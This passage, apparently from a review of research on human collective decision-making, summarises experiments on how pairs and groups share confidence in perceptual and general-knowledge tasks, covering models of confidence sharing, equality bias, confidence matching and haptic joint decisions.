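The direct signal sharing model came from earlier work by Sorkin, Hays and West (2001). *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) describes their experiment, in which people did a visual detection task first alone and then in groups. Groups did better than their members had done alone, and the model predicted the gains well for small groups. If *n* members are equally sensitive and their errors are independent, the model predicts that the group's slope will be √*n* times that of one member, so a group of nine should be three times as sensitive. In larger groups, sensitivity grew more slowly with group size than the model predicted.

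Sorkin's results and the 2010 results are compatible for pairs of similar ability. When the partners' noise is equal, dividing by σ or by σ² gives both readings the same relative weight, so the two models agree. They conflict when the partners are unequal. According to Sorkin's model, adding a member never hurts a group that combines its information well, however poor that member's eyesight. The model also implies that two people can exchange information as faithfully as two areas of the same brain.

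Social psychologists had long known that groups rarely outperform their best member, and had blamed rivalry, groupthink and people making less effort in groups. In the confidence-sharing model, a group can fail to outperform its best member even when everyone tries hard and reports their confidence honestly, because confidence doesn't reveal enough about who has the better evidence.

In the second experiment of 2010, however, the partners had little chance to learn whose view was worse, because the person with the worse view changed from trial to trial. In 2012, Bahrami and colleagues removed this difficulty by testing both members of each pair alone, then secretly adding noise to every display the weaker one saw. The pairs got feedback throughout, so the difference in accuracy should have been obvious. Even so, the 15 pairs who could talk did significantly worse than their better member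 (*p* = 0.03).

Another 15 pairs faced the same lasting handicap but couldn't talk. They saw only each other's choices and confidence ratings on a five-step scale. These pairs did about as well as their better member (*p* = 0.17) and significantly better than the pairs who talked (*p* = 0.014). If anything, they did slightly better than the confidence-sharing model predicted (*p* = 0.08).

The break-even ratio is therefore not a fixed limit on what unequal partners can achieve. Bahrami and colleagues suspect that conversation encourages people to assume that a partner's opinion is as reliable as their own. Ratings may also make a partner's habits easier to learn. Someone who sees that her partner is often wrong when he gives a "4" can start to discount that rating, and she then knows something about his noise as well as his confidence. This would move the pair towards direct signal sharing,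 where a weak partner does no harm.

### Adolescents

In *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence*, Haller, Bang and colleagues (2018) repeated the original task with 37 pairs of adolescent male friends. They analysed 34 pairs, excluding those in which someone had performed close to chance. They expected adolescents to gain less than adults from deciding together, because the ability to judge one's own performance on this task keeps improving until adulthood.

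Pairs in both age groups beat their better member. The collective benefit was 1.13 for the 18 pairs aged 8 to 13 and 1.25 for the 16 pairs aged 14 to 17. Given how similar the partners were, the confidence-sharing model predicts about 1.20 for the younger pairs and 1.24 for the older ones. The older pairs reached the predicted level, but the younger pairs fell significantly short of it (*p* = 0.033).

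In the first half of the experiment, the younger pairs did as well as the model predicted, but in the second half they no longer reliably beat their better member. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because their individual performance didn't decline. Haller and colleagues suggest that the ability to decide together develops early, while the ability to keep cooperating takes longer. But the evidence for any age difference is weak. Over the whole experiment, the two groups' collective benefits didn't differ significantly (*p* = 0.087), and only three of the younger participants were under ten.

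All participants in this study were male, as in the 2010 adult experiments. Haller and colleagues cite two adult studies with similar tasks that found comparable results for male, female and mixed pairs.

### Smells

People in Western countries often struggle to put smells into words, so smell is a demanding test of the idea that talking helps pairs share perceptions. In *Human pairs show collective benefit in olfactory perception despite individual differences*, Yavuz, Sayahpour and colleagues (2025) used a standard clinical test with scented pens. In the discrimination task, participants sniffed three pens and picked the one that smelled different. In the identification task, they matched a smell to one of four words. Each task had 16 trials.

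The researchers tested 53 people individually, and 40 of them returned about six weeks later to work in pairs. Ten pairs had members of similar ability, and the other ten paired a strong performer with a weak one. On each trial, both partners answered privately, discussed the smell for 30 to 45 seconds and gave a joint answer. They got no feedback.

Yavuz and colleagues registered their main comparisons in advance, so they could not pick the best-looking analysis afterwards. Across all pairs, joint scores were not significantly higher than the better member's on either task (*p* = 0.21 for discrimination, and an average difference of exactly zero for identification). In an additional analysis, pairs beat the average of their two members on both tasks. This rules out their having chosen between the two members' answers at random, but they could have beaten the average by often following the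 better member.

The other registered prediction was that similar partners would benefit more. The researchers tested it with ability scores from each of the two days:

| Task | Similarity measured six weeks earlier | Similarity measured on the day of the joint task |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | *p* = 0.018 | *p* = 0.078 |
| Identification | *p* = 0.71 | *p* = 0.005 |

Similarity significantly predicted the benefit in two of the four analyses. The earlier scores provide the better test, because with same-day scores, similarity and benefit share a denominator, the better member's score, so luck in that score affects both. The analyses using earlier scores support the prediction for discrimination but not for identification. None of the four can confirm the break-even ratio of 0.41, because test scores are not slopes and even people who guess get a quarter or a third of the answers right.

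The disagreement data leave it unclear how similarity helps. When exactly one partner was right, pairs chose the correct answer 72% of the time in discrimination and 64% in identification. When both started out wrong, discussion almost never led them to the correct answer. Partners of similar ability tended to disagree less often, but they were no better at resolving their disagreements. Participants' private confidence tracked their accuracy, so they had useful information to share. Yet pairs used more expressions such as "I'm sure" and "maybe" in the disagreements they resolved wrongly. The most likely reason is that hard trials led to both more discussion and more errors.

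### General knowledge and changing scenes

A much larger study shows why the choice of benchmark matters. In *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) gave 105 pairs of Australian students general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. Participants first answered alone. When they then discussed each question and agreed on an answer, accuracy rose by 6.6 to 10.4 percentage points, depending on how confident the members generally were. People who answered a second time without any contact didn't improve.

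These gains are relative to the participants' own first answers, not to those of the better member. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 17.5 points, so the better of two people drawn at random would score about ten points above average. A pair could therefore have gained about as much by always following its better member. Part of the spread was luck, though, because the researchers kept only ten questions per test. The study shows that discussion helped people on average, but not that pairs did better than their better member.

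An experiment on change blindness found a clearer gain. Change blindness is people's tendency to miss large changes in a scene when something briefly interrupts their view. In *Dyadic interaction enhances sensitivity and shifts decision criterion*, Kawachi and Kawachi (2026) had 22 pairs of friends view photographs that flickered on and off. In half of the trials, an object appeared in only one version of the photograph. Participants judged privately whether anything had changed, then discussed it and answered together.

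Individuals noticed 53% of the changes and pairs noticed 70%, while false alarms stayed at about 1%. The pairs also scored higher than their better members on a measure of sensitivity that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection (0.918 against 0.889, *p* < 0.001). In a follow-up, 26 people answered alone, waited 15 seconds and answered again. They didn't improve, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the pairs' gain. An earlier study (Kawachi and Kawachi, 2025) found a similar improvement for simple striped patches.

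Kawachi and Kawachi suggest that partners may not need similar ability in this kind of task. They didn't test this directly, but there is good reason to expect it. In the original contrast task, both partners have noisy evidence about the same question, and a weak observer can be confidently wrong. Here, someone who has spotted a change usually knows it, while someone who has missed it has little evidence that nothing changed, so even a weak observer can contribute the changes that her partner missed. If each partner independently noticed 53% of the changes, at least one of them would notice 78%, which left plenty of room for a gain.

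The person who noticed a change can also tell her partner what changed, as well as how sure she is. If she says that a lamp appeared on the left, he can check that against what he remembers. A pair in the contrast task has no such object to describe, so confidence matters much more there.

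## Does the gain require conversation or stated confidence?

The pairs in the contrast task told each other how sure they were, but they also talked about what they had seen and, in most experiments, learned after each trial who had been right. Any of this might have helped them. Other experiments removed the conversation, the feedback, or any statement of confidence.

### Pairs who never met

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) removed the interaction. He gave 38 people the contrast task one at a time and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Afterwards he paired people with similar scores, rescaled the ratings so that everyone had the same average and spread, and took the more confident person's answer on each trial. Without the rescaling, people who give high ratings out of habit would have won most disagreements.

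This maximum-confidence rule was correct on 69.9% of trials, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. It was more accurate than the better member in 18 of the 19 pairs, and adding a third person raised accuracy to 71.9%. The rule also worked for general-knowledge questions about which of two European countries had the larger area or population.

The gain was small because confidence was a weak guide to who was right. The rule matters only when partners disagree. If their errors were independent, they would have disagreed on about 44% of trials, and the more confident partner would have been right in about 56% of those. That is only slightly better than chance, but it was enough for the pair to beat its better member.

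Koriat's participants never spoke to each other, but they stated their confidence on a numerical scale. His result therefore shows that a pair can gain without conversation, but not that it can gain without explicit metacognition.

### When most people are wrong

The rule of following the more confident member can also make decisions worse. In other experiments, people judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and the researchers deliberately included many items that most people get wrong. On those items, the more confident member of each pair was right only 19.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the better member and 31.9% for the less confident member. On the remaining items, the rule helped as before, raising accuracy from 82.5% to 85.9%.

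Koriat explains both results with a model in which people answer a question with two possible answers by bringing to mind a few relevant cues, more or less at random, and picking the answer that most of the cues support. The more the cues agree, the more confident people feel. People in the same culture, or with similar visual systems, draw on much the same cues, so the popular answer is usually the one given with more confidence.

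His example is whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney. Suppose that 70% of the cues in people's heads favour Sydney, perhaps because they hear about it more often, and that each person thinks of five cues. About 84% of people will then answer "Sydney". On average, 77% of the cues they thought of will support their answer, compared with 64% for the people who answer "Canberra". If two people who disagree meet and their confidence differs, the one who says "Sydney" will be more confident about 88% of the time.

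Confidence is thus a good guide to the truth only where common knowledge is mostly right. Common knowledge is probably right on most everyday questions, and Koriat had to search for exceptions. But the exceptions limit what sharing confidence can do for a group, because when most members hold the same misconception, they will usually sound surer than those who don't.

The model also applies to a single person. When people did the line and shape tasks twice, a week apart, taking the more confident of each person's two answers raised accuracy on the ordinary items from 81.2% to 82.5%. The gain was smaller than with two people because a person's two answers were much more alike. Still, it suggests that comparing confidence can be useful to someone alone, since a person who has changed her mind can consider which time she felt surer.

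### Real partners against the rule

Bang and colleagues tested whether the maximum-confidence rule could replace real interaction. They had private confidence ratings and joint decisions from 29 pairs of male friends. Partners in all the pairs saw each other's choices and ratings, and those in 15 pairs could also talk. The two groups did not differ significantly on any measure, so the researchers pooled them.

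The rule beat the better member only if the weaker partner was at least 60% as sensitive as the better one. The break-even point in the weighted confidence sharing model is 41%, but the model assumes that people judge their own evidence accurately, and these participants' ratings were only weakly related to their accuracy.

When the weaker partner was at least 80% as sensitive as the better one, the rule did as well as the real pairs. When the difference was larger, the real pairs did better. They seem to have learned how reliable each other's ratings were. In disagreements, pairs tended to follow the partner whose confidence better separated his correct answers from his errors, and this tendency explained about 30% of the variation between pairs. However, Bang and colleagues' measure of metacognitive sensitivity tends to be higher for people who do the task better, so some pairs may simply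 have followed the partner who was better at the task.

Rescaling the ratings helped partners who saw about equally well, but hurt those who didn't. When two people see equally well, a difference in their average confidence only reflects how they use the scale, so removing it makes their ratings easier to compare. But someone who sees much better than their partner should be more confident on average, and rescaling hides that difference.

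Bang and colleagues also tried taking the faster answer on each trial, since people usually respond faster when they are sure. This rule beat the better member in only five of the 29 pairs. A programming error prevented the researchers from adjusting for people who are always quick, but the confidence rule did better even without any adjustment, so speed alone seems to be a poor substitute for a confidence rating.

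### Talk, ratings or both

The experiments with unequal partners suggested that ratings might work better than talk. In 2012, Bahrami and colleagues also compared ratings with talk for partners who saw equally clear displays. Partners in every pair saw each other's choices and got feedback.

| What partners could also share | Pairs | Did they beat their better member? |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | 15 | Yes (*p* < 0.0001) |
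| Talk and ratings | 15 | Yes (*p* = 0.026) |
| Ratings | 15 | Not reliably (*p* = 0.064) |
| Nothing | 14 | No |

Pairs who only talked gained significantly more than pairs who talked and also rated their confidence (*p* = 0.016). Pairs who only shared ratings came closer to the confidence-sharing prediction than pairs who shared nothing (*p* = 0.02), but fell short of it. The first and last rows use data from the 2010 experiments, so differences between the groups of volunteers may have contributed to these results.

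Bahrami and colleagues suggest that rating one's confidence takes attention away from the conversation. People have said things like "I saw it clearly" or "I was not so sure" all their lives, but have rarely had to turn that feeling into a number from 1 to 5. Partners spontaneously used a numerical scale in only one of the 30 recorded sessions the researchers analysed. The poor results for ratings may therefore reflect the awkwardness of stating confidence as a number.

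*The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition* argues that the gain is more than the statistical benefit of a second opinion, because pairs who shared only their choices did not achieve it. Koriat's result shows that a second opinion with a confidence rating can be enough, even without discussion.

Conversation may also do more than convey answers and confidence. In the general-knowledge study by Blanchard and colleagues, participants also took a test in which they saw a partner's answer and confidence percentage but couldn't talk. For pairs in which both people were generally unconfident, this worked about as well as talking. For pairs with at least one generally confident member, seeing the partner's rating added 5 to 6 percentage points, while talking added about 10. Generally confident people may ignore a number on a screen but have to respond when a partner disagrees out loud.

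However, the talking condition always came after the ratings condition, and only the talking condition required partners to agree. The study also had no condition in which participants saw a partner's answer without the confidence rating, so it can't show how much the rating itself contributed.

### Learning without feedback

Partners who find out the answer after each trial can learn how far to trust each other. Bahrami and colleagues describe an experiment in which some pairs were never told the answers. At first these pairs gained nothing from working together. By the end they did as well as pairs who had received feedback throughout, so feedback only sped up the learning.

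Bahrami and colleagues propose that a partner's confidence can substitute for the missing feedback. Suppose Emil thinks, with little confidence, that the target was in the first display, and Dina is certain that it was in the second. If Dina is sincere, Emil was probably wrong, so he can treat her certainty as a noisy report of the right answer and learn to trust such faint impressions less. Because the signal is noisy, he needs more trials than he would with real feedback.

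This would give explicit metacognition a social use beyond making the current decision, because outcomes are often too distant or too complex to learn from.

The experiment doesn't show that partners learned this way, because they might have improved by getting better at talking to each other. A more direct test would be to secretly alter the confidence one partner sees and check whether that partner learns the wrong lesson. Koriat's misleading items suggest this could also happen naturally, when two people with the same misconception each take the other's certainty as confirmation.

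### A handle instead of words

In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2021) removed both conversation and confidence ratings. They tested 17 pairs of people who were not friends, separated by a curtain and hearing noise through headphones. Each participant did the contrast task by moving a handle left for the first display or right for the second. If the partners disagreed, motors linked the two handles so that they moved as one, and each partner could feel how hard the other was pushing. The pair then had to move the linked handles to one side.

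These pairs performed much like pairs who talk. Their slopes didn't differ significantly from the predictions of the weighted confidence sharing model (*p* = 0.62). The 13 pairs whose weaker partner was more than 40% as sensitive as the better one outperformed their better member, and the other four did worse than theirs. The best-fitting line for collective benefit was 0.66 + 0.64*r*, close to the model's 0.71 + 0.71*r*, where *r* is again the ratio of the partners' slopes.

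They were also fast, with joint decisions taking 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 13.9 seconds for pairs who talked in the earlier research. The second figure comes from only five groups in a different laboratory, but pushing a handle is very likely quicker than having a conversation.

Pezzulo and his co-authors found that the partner who moved first got their way about two-thirds of the time. Partners whose answer was chosen also pushed harder, with an average peak force of 0.75 newtons against 0.43 for the others. The researchers conclude that people shared confidence through the timing and force of their movements.

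The direction in which the handles first left a small zone around the starting point was the best predictor of the final choice, matching it 88.5% of the time. But by then the pair had already begun to carry out its decision, which makes the result less impressive. More importantly, the researchers never asked participants how confident they were. They inferred from the model's fit and from who took the lead that partners shared confidence.

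### Confidence in movement

Coucke, Heinrich and colleagues (2024) did collect confidence ratings in *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making*. Groups of two, three or four people sat around a touchscreen, behind cardboard barriers that hid everything but their arms. They saw four striped patches for half a second and had to find the one tilted differently. Each person privately entered an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The group then decided by sliding their fingers to the corners of the screen until everyone was in the same corner.

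People who had given high ratings moved faster towards their preferred corner, were slower to abandon it, and were more likely to get their way. A person's speed in the first second predicted whether the group would adopt their answer, even after accounting for whether the answer was right and how accurate the person generally was.

The 44 groups were about 11 percentage points more accurate than their average member, but 5 points less accurate than their best. Only 11 groups beat their best member. Groups improved during the experiment while their members' private answers did not, so people seem to have learned to use each other's movements. But a finger sliding across a screen is a less precise signal than force on a shared handle. It may show confidence, an attempt to persuade, or a decision to go along with the others. Choosing among four options is also harder than choosing between two.

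Larger groups can coordinate through movement too. In *Best-of-n decision making by human groups* (Coucke, Dorigo and colleagues, 2026), groups of 7 to 10 people steered identical avatars around a virtual landscape and had to gather at the largest of four sites within 100 seconds, without speaking. When the researchers told two members which site was right, the group succeeded in 98% of trials, although the others didn't know who had been told. Well-informed people can therefore lead through movement alone. But the experiment didn't test how well people convey finer degrees of confidence, because the leaders knew the answer for certain.

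### Implicit channels and implicit confidence

Pezzulo and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that people don't need explicit communication to make the best joint decisions, and they make a good case for a simple choice between left and right. But Shea and colleagues' hypothesis is about what happens inside each person. Someone can bring a reliability signal into working memory and then communicate it by pushing.

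A participant who thinks "that was definitely the second display" may push harder because of that thought. Participants in the handle experiment had time for such thoughts, since each had chosen an answer before the handles were linked. Participants in the finger experiment had just rated their confidence, so they had made an explicit judgment of some kind.

The pushes may also have involved no metacognition. A strong impression of the target could produce a strong push even if the person did not represent how reliable that impression was. One reviewer of *Confidence over competence* raised this problem about its task, in which people tracked moving dots with a joystick. Participants could have pushed the joystick further whenever more of the dots seemed to move together, without judging their own accuracy.

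Unequal pairs provide some evidence against this for the handle. Suppose each partner pushed in proportion to the raw reading, *x*, without dividing it by its noise. The partner with poorer eyesight would tend to get more extreme readings, and would win too often. Adding *x*₁ and *x*₂ gives the pair a slope of

*S* = 2*s*₁*s*₂ / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

For partners with slopes of 1 and 0.3, this is 0.57, while weighted confidence sharing predicts 0.92 and the line fitted to the real pairs gives 0.85. The pairs' pushes therefore seem to have reflected reliability as well as strength, which would count as metacognition under Shea and colleagues' definition. But only four pairs were this unequal, and feedback could have taught the weaker partners to give way.

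It is harder to tell whether the metacognition was implicit. The best hint comes from Coucke and colleagues, who measured how well each person's confidence ratings, and separately their movements, distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Both were informative, but people with more informative ratings did not have more informative movements. We would expect them to if movements simply expressed the confidence people had just reported.

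A real correlation could easily have gone undetected, because measures of metacognitive sensitivity are unreliable and each person completed at most 64 trials. People's movements also depended on what the rest of the group did, so someone with a correct answer but little confidence might have moved decisively because two others were heading for the same corner.

Other animals can convey confidence without making an explicit judgment. According to *Confidence Sharing*, the intensity of threat displays in many species often indicates an animal's real chances of winning a fight, and opponents back down in response. Humans might have kept a similar ability and used it on the handle.

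If they did, the hypothesis would lose its best-known example. The gain in the contrast task would no longer be evidence that coordination depends on explicit metacognition, even though people who talk use explicit reports to achieve that gain. The case for the hypothesis would then rest on the greater flexibility of explicit reports. Pezzulo and colleagues expect talk to work better for open-ended problems such as legal proceedings. Even their task worked only because the experimenters had first given each direction a meaning.

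### An experiment that could separate them

Only explicit metacognition depends heavily on working memory, so an experiment could give participants a second task while they judge the displays, such as mentally reordering a string of letters. Some pairs would settle disagreements with the linked handles, and others by exchanging ratings.

The load should make the ratings less informative, so pairs who exchange them should gain less. If the handle conveys implicit confidence, pairs who use it should keep most of their gain. If it conveys explicit confidence, their gain should shrink too. For two equally sensitive partners, the collective benefit would fall from at most 1.41 towards 1, the level they would reach by settling disagreements with a coin toss.

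The experimenters would have to check that the letters didn't also make people worse at seeing the target. They would also need to separate sending confidence from receiving it, because a distracted person might push normally but fail to notice how hard a partner is pushing. To do this, they could record the pushes of people under load and play them through the handle to partners who have no other task. The pairs who use the handle should never rate their confidence, since being asked to might prompt an explicit judgment. The study would also need far more than 15 pairs per group, because with so few, failing to find an effect of the load would be very weak evidence that there isn't one.

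A separate group could occasionally rate their confidence after the joint decision. The experimenters could then look only at trials that a participant called a pure guess. If she had pushed the handle harder on those trials when she was right than when she was wrong, the force of her push would have conveyed something about her reliability that she couldn't report.

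## Why do partners misjudge each other's confidence?

Partners who push a shared handle at least feel the same force, but when partners state their confidence, the speaker must turn a private feeling into a word or a number, and the listener must work out what the speaker meant. Bang and colleagues use the term "mapping problem" for the question of which public expression should stand for which strength of private evidence.

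Bang (2015), in *On Confidence in Individual and Group Decision-Making*, asked 154 people how likely they are to be right when they use everyday expressions of confidence. On average, "not so sure" came lowest, followed by "pretty sure", "sure" and "absolutely sure". But people differed widely in the probability they meant by each expression, so two people who agree on the order can still misunderstand each other.

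Even one person's use of a confidence scale drifts. In three datasets that Bang analysed, people gave higher confidence ratings just after giving a high one, even after accounting for how clear the display was and whether they were right. In two of the three, the previous rating could shift the next one by more than whether they were right did. A partner who has learned how confident someone is when they say "4" may therefore misjudge the same rating a few minutes later.

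Suppose a modest expert says "70%" on questions she gets right 85% of the time, and a bold novice says "90%" on questions he gets right 60% of the time. Each question has two possible answers, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 43% of the questions. Someone who takes both percentages at face value will expect the novice to be right in 79% of these disagreements, but it is actually the expert who is right that often. If the pair always follows whoever sounds surer, it will be right 60% of the time, compared with 85% for the expert alone.

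The expert could solve this without becoming well calibrated. If she said "95%" instead, both partners would be overconfident, but the pair would follow her and be right 85% of the time. To choose between two answers, partners only need whoever states more confidence to be more likely to be right. Calibration matters for other decisions, such as whether to check an answer they agree on. If the partners gave the same answer with "95%" and "90%" confidence, their numbers would imply less than a 1% chance of error, when the real chance would be about 10%.

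Learning how a partner uses the confidence scale is hard because the partner is trying to learn the same thing and may be adjusting in response. It also takes many trials and a good memory to learn how often someone is right at each level of confidence.

### A shared vocabulary

Partners who talk can develop a common way of expressing confidence. According to *Joint perceptual decision-making*, Fusaroli and colleagues transcribed the conversations of 16 pairs doing the contrast task for *Coming to Terms* (2012) and found 35 types of confidence expression, such as variations on "I saw something".

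Partners readily picked up each other's ways of speaking, but this general imitation didn't improve their decisions. The pairs who did better converged on the same vocabulary for the task, which *Instituting interaction* describes as a stable set of terms that worked as a scale. In Bang's example, two people who both speak in degrees of "sure" can easily compare "unsure" with "pretty sure", but the comparison is harder if one talks about being sure and the other about knowing.

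The correlation was strong, but it came from only 16 pairs, and success may have encouraged partners to keep using the words that had worked. Assigning some pairs a common vocabulary and others mismatched ones would show whether sharing words itself helps. Bang's survey suggests that sharing words isn't enough, since people mean different things by "pretty sure". In conversation, though, partners can ask each other what they mean.

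### Equal weight for unequal partners

Partners who understand each other's confidence ratings must still decide how far to trust them. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) studied how pairs in Denmark, Iran and China do this in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*. In the main experiment, 94 male students did the contrast task in pairs without talking. They saw each other's answers and confidence ratings, and when they disagreed, one of them, chosen at random, decided for the pair. Both then got feedback.

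The researchers assumed that participants used this feedback to estimate how often they and their partner were right, *p*ₛ for self and *p*ₒ for the other. The person making the joint decision then combined these estimates with the two confidence ratings, *r*ₛ and *r*ₒ:

*D* = *p*ₛ*r*ₛ + γ*p*ₒ*r*ₒ

Ratings are positive for the second display and negative for the first, and the person answers "second" if *D* is positive. γ measures how much the partner's opinion influences the decision, beyond what the ratings and track records account for. Suppose Emil has been right 60% of the time and gives the second display a 2, while Dina has been right 80% of the time and gives the first display a 3. If Emil decides, *D* is 1.2 − 2.4γ, so he adopts Dina's answer if his γ is above 0.5.

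For each participant, the researchers calculated the γ that best fitted that person's decisions and the γ that would have made the joint decisions most accurate. The model correctly predicted 83% of the decisions. Better partners gave the other person's opinion too much weight, and weaker partners gave it too little. Mahmoodi and colleagues call this the equality bias, a tendency to treat a partner as roughly an equal.

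Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) gives a sense of its size. When partners disagreed, the better one was right about 70% of the time. Yet better partners gave way in more than 40% of the disagreements they settled, and weaker partners in only about 50%. The article suggests that better partners should have given way 30% of the time, but that is right only if they can tell which 30% they got wrong. If the confidence ratings don't help them tell, they should never give way, because doing so at random 30% of the time would reduce their accuracy in disagreements from 70% to 58%.

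Three further experiments tested possible explanations:

| Change to the task | Participants | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A running score of both partners' accuracy | 22 in Iran | People forget who has done better |
| Hidden noise on the weaker partner's display | 26 in Denmark, 20 in Iran | The difference in ability is too small to notice |
| Money bets instead of confidence ratings | 34 in the UK | People have no incentive to get it right |

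The bias persisted in all three. The experiment with bets is the least convincing, because the average bonus was only £2.50, and people might behave differently when a mistake is expensive.

The researchers also found no significant differences between countries, although they had chosen countries with very different levels of trust in other people. In an international survey that Bang cites, 52% of Chinese respondents agreed that most people can be trusted, compared with 11% of Iranians. All the participants in the experiments were male students doing one visual task, which is too narrow a basis for Medical Xpress's conclusion that the equality bias appears to be a universal human trait.

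Partners do seem to adjust to differences in reliability, but not enough. In the experiments on the maximum-confidence rule, pairs tended to follow the person whose ratings were more informative. Bahador Bahrami, the senior researcher on the 2015 study, suggests that people adjust too little because they want to share responsibility for mistakes and because weaker partners want to feel included. *Making better decisions in groups* adds that equal treatment may avoid conflict. The 2015 experiments didn't test these motives.

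### Deciding together from the start

In most of these experiments, partners committed to an answer before learning what the other thought. Hertz, Romand-Monnier and colleagues (2016), in *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, left out this step in one condition. Pairs searched a display for an odd item. In one condition, they answered privately and then discussed any disagreement. In the other, they immediately negotiated a joint answer without answering privately first.

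Pairs who had gained nothing from working together when each partner answered privately first did better when they decided jointly from the start. Some of this improvement could be chance, because pairs selected for a poor result will tend to do better next time. A second experiment provides better evidence. The researchers secretly added noise to one partner's display, which made the pairs less successful when they answered privately first. These pairs also did better when they skipped the private answers. The more reliable partner then dominated, as he should have, whereas pairs who answered privately first gave the less reliable partner too much credit.

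This is surprising, because groups usually benefit when their members form independent opinions. One plausible reason is that a private answer gives each person a position that the other feels obliged to consider, but someone who saw nothing and hasn't yet answered can let their partner speak. Hertz and colleagues accept that early influence may hurt groups under ideal conditions, so the benefit probably depends on how unequal the partners are.

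### Confidence matching

Partners also change how much confidence they express. Bang asked 30 pairs of students in Tehran to do the contrast task both alone and together. When they worked together, the computer applied the maximum-confidence rule to their ratings on a six-step scale. They couldn't talk, so each partner could influence the joint decision only through their rating.

Partners' average confidence ratings were more similar when they worked together than when they worked alone, with the correlation, after accounting for accuracy, rising from 0.28 to 0.69. People also gave higher ratings just after their partner had given a high one. Partners didn't match confidence because they had become equally accurate, since their accuracy differed slightly more when they worked together. They also weren't competing to appear more confident, because their overall confidence stayed about the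 same. The effect also appeared in longer sessions at Oxford and with a continuous rating scale.

Matching is a simple answer to the mapping problem. Each partner copies how often the other gives high and low ratings. If they are equally good at the task, a "5" then means roughly the same thing for both, so the pair can safely follow the higher rating.

When partners are unequally accurate, matching each other's confidence hides useful information. Suppose Dina's chance of being right ranges from 70% on the hardest trials to 100% on the easiest, while Emil's ranges from 50% to 80%. After matching, both spread their ratings evenly from 1 to 6, so Dina's 3 corresponds to an 82% chance of being right and Emil's 5 to a 74% chance. If they disagree with these ratings, the pair follows Emil, who is less likely to be right. To avoid this, Dina would have to give higher ratings than Emil on average.

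Bang's modelling confirms that matching confidence works well when partners are equally competent. It's also a reasonable strategy when they are poor judges of who is better. But matching makes unequal pairs do worse, and researchers saw a similar effect when they rescaled people's ratings to have the same average. Bang regards this rescaling as an extreme form of matching.

Matching confidence may matter less when partners can talk. Blanchard and colleagues measured how far partners' confidence converged within a single general-knowledge question. It converged whether they talked or only saw each other's ratings, but more convergence predicted larger gains in accuracy only when they couldn't talk. Pairs who talked gained more accuracy overall, so something else must have helped them, perhaps hearing each other's reasons. Blanchard and colleagues also cite evidence that less confident partners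 raise their confidence more than their partners lower theirs, so a pair can become surer without becoming more accurate.

### Does the feeling change, or only the report?

Someone who gives higher ratings next to a confident partner may feel surer, or may just be adapting to how the partner expresses confidence. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, tried to separate these possibilities in two experiments with 29 and 59 participants. People judged dots or colours alongside partners they believed were earlier participants, but a computer generated the partners' responses. All the partners were right about 80% of the time, though some averaged 67% confidence and others 92%.

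In one session, participants got no feedback and earned more if their confidence matched their accuracy. They had no incentive to misreport it, but they could use their partner's confidence to judge how hard the task was. In the other session, they got feedback on every trial, and the more confident partner's answer counted for both. This gave them a reason to match their partner's confidence, so that neither person would always decide for both.

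Participants matched their confidence to their partner's in both sessions. Without feedback, they were about 5 percentage points more confident with the confident partner than with the unconfident one. With feedback and a joint decision, the difference was about 7.5 points. These effects are large, given that people's confidence ratings for right and wrong answers differed by only about 5 points.

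To measure private confidence, the researchers offered participants a second, easier look at the display on about a third of the trials. People who feel unsure should accept more often. In the session with feedback, participants were more likely to decline the second look at the same confidence rating when their partner was unconfident. They seem to have felt surer than they said, which suggests that their partner had changed only how they expressed their confidence.

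Without feedback, the relationship between confidence ratings and requests for a second look was similar with both partners, which suggests that people's feelings of confidence had changed along with their reports. The direct evidence for this is weaker. People asked for more second looks with the unconfident partner, but the difference wasn't significant in either experiment (*p* = 0.09 and *p* = 0.10). Some participants almost always wanted another look and others almost never did, so habit may have obscured any effect.

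Participants recognised which partner was more confident and matched that partner's confidence, but didn't rate that partner as significantly more accurate. They could adapt the confidence they reported to the listener while keeping a separate private estimate, which fits the idea that explicit metacognition helps people communicate. But they used the private estimate to decide whether to look again, which benefits the individual.

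*The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition* provides more evidence that other people can affect confidence itself. Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami had 16 pairs bet on their answers in the contrast task, first privately and then together. The researchers adjusted the contrast so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Some trials had no target, and on others the partners saw the target in different displays. The strength of the evidence and agreement with the partner both affected the bets, and the two effects simply added together.

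It is reasonable for agreement to have some influence. If two people are each right 71% of the time and their errors are independent, they will be right 86% of the time when they agree, and each will be right 50% of the time when they disagree. But agreement is uninformative on a trial with no target, and participants couldn't tell which trials those were.

In *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence*, Esmaily, Zabbah and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of private uncertainty that people can't easily adjust to please a partner. They compared people who made visual decisions alone with people who exchanged confidence, then repeated the experiment with preregistered predictions. Participants' reported confidence followed the social information they received, and so did their uncertainty, which the researchers inferred from pupil size.

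Exchanging confidence also changed a brain signal that reflects the build-up of evidence for a decision. Esmaily and colleagues reproduced the behaviour with a model in which a partner's confidence acts as an extra input while evidence accumulates. Two simulated partners built this way came to match each other's confidence without a rule requiring it. This makes it less likely that people match only out of politeness. Pupil size is an indirect measure, though, because it can also change with effort or arousal.

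If a partner's confidence changes a person's private confidence, the two people's reports are no longer fully independent, and a listener who hears both may count the same evidence twice. If it changes only the confidence the person expresses, that person still has a separate estimate, which someone might recover by asking in private.

### When equal weighting is reasonable

Treating a partner as an equal can be reasonable. Two strangers who don't know which of them is better have no reason to favour either opinion, except how confident each person is about the question. People are also poor judges of their own relative ability. Bang cites research in which people with little competence thought they were about as good as everyone else, and people who received expert advice gave too much weight to their own views. If both partners gave their own opinions the extra weight they thought they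 deserved, they could become harder to persuade without becoming more accurate.

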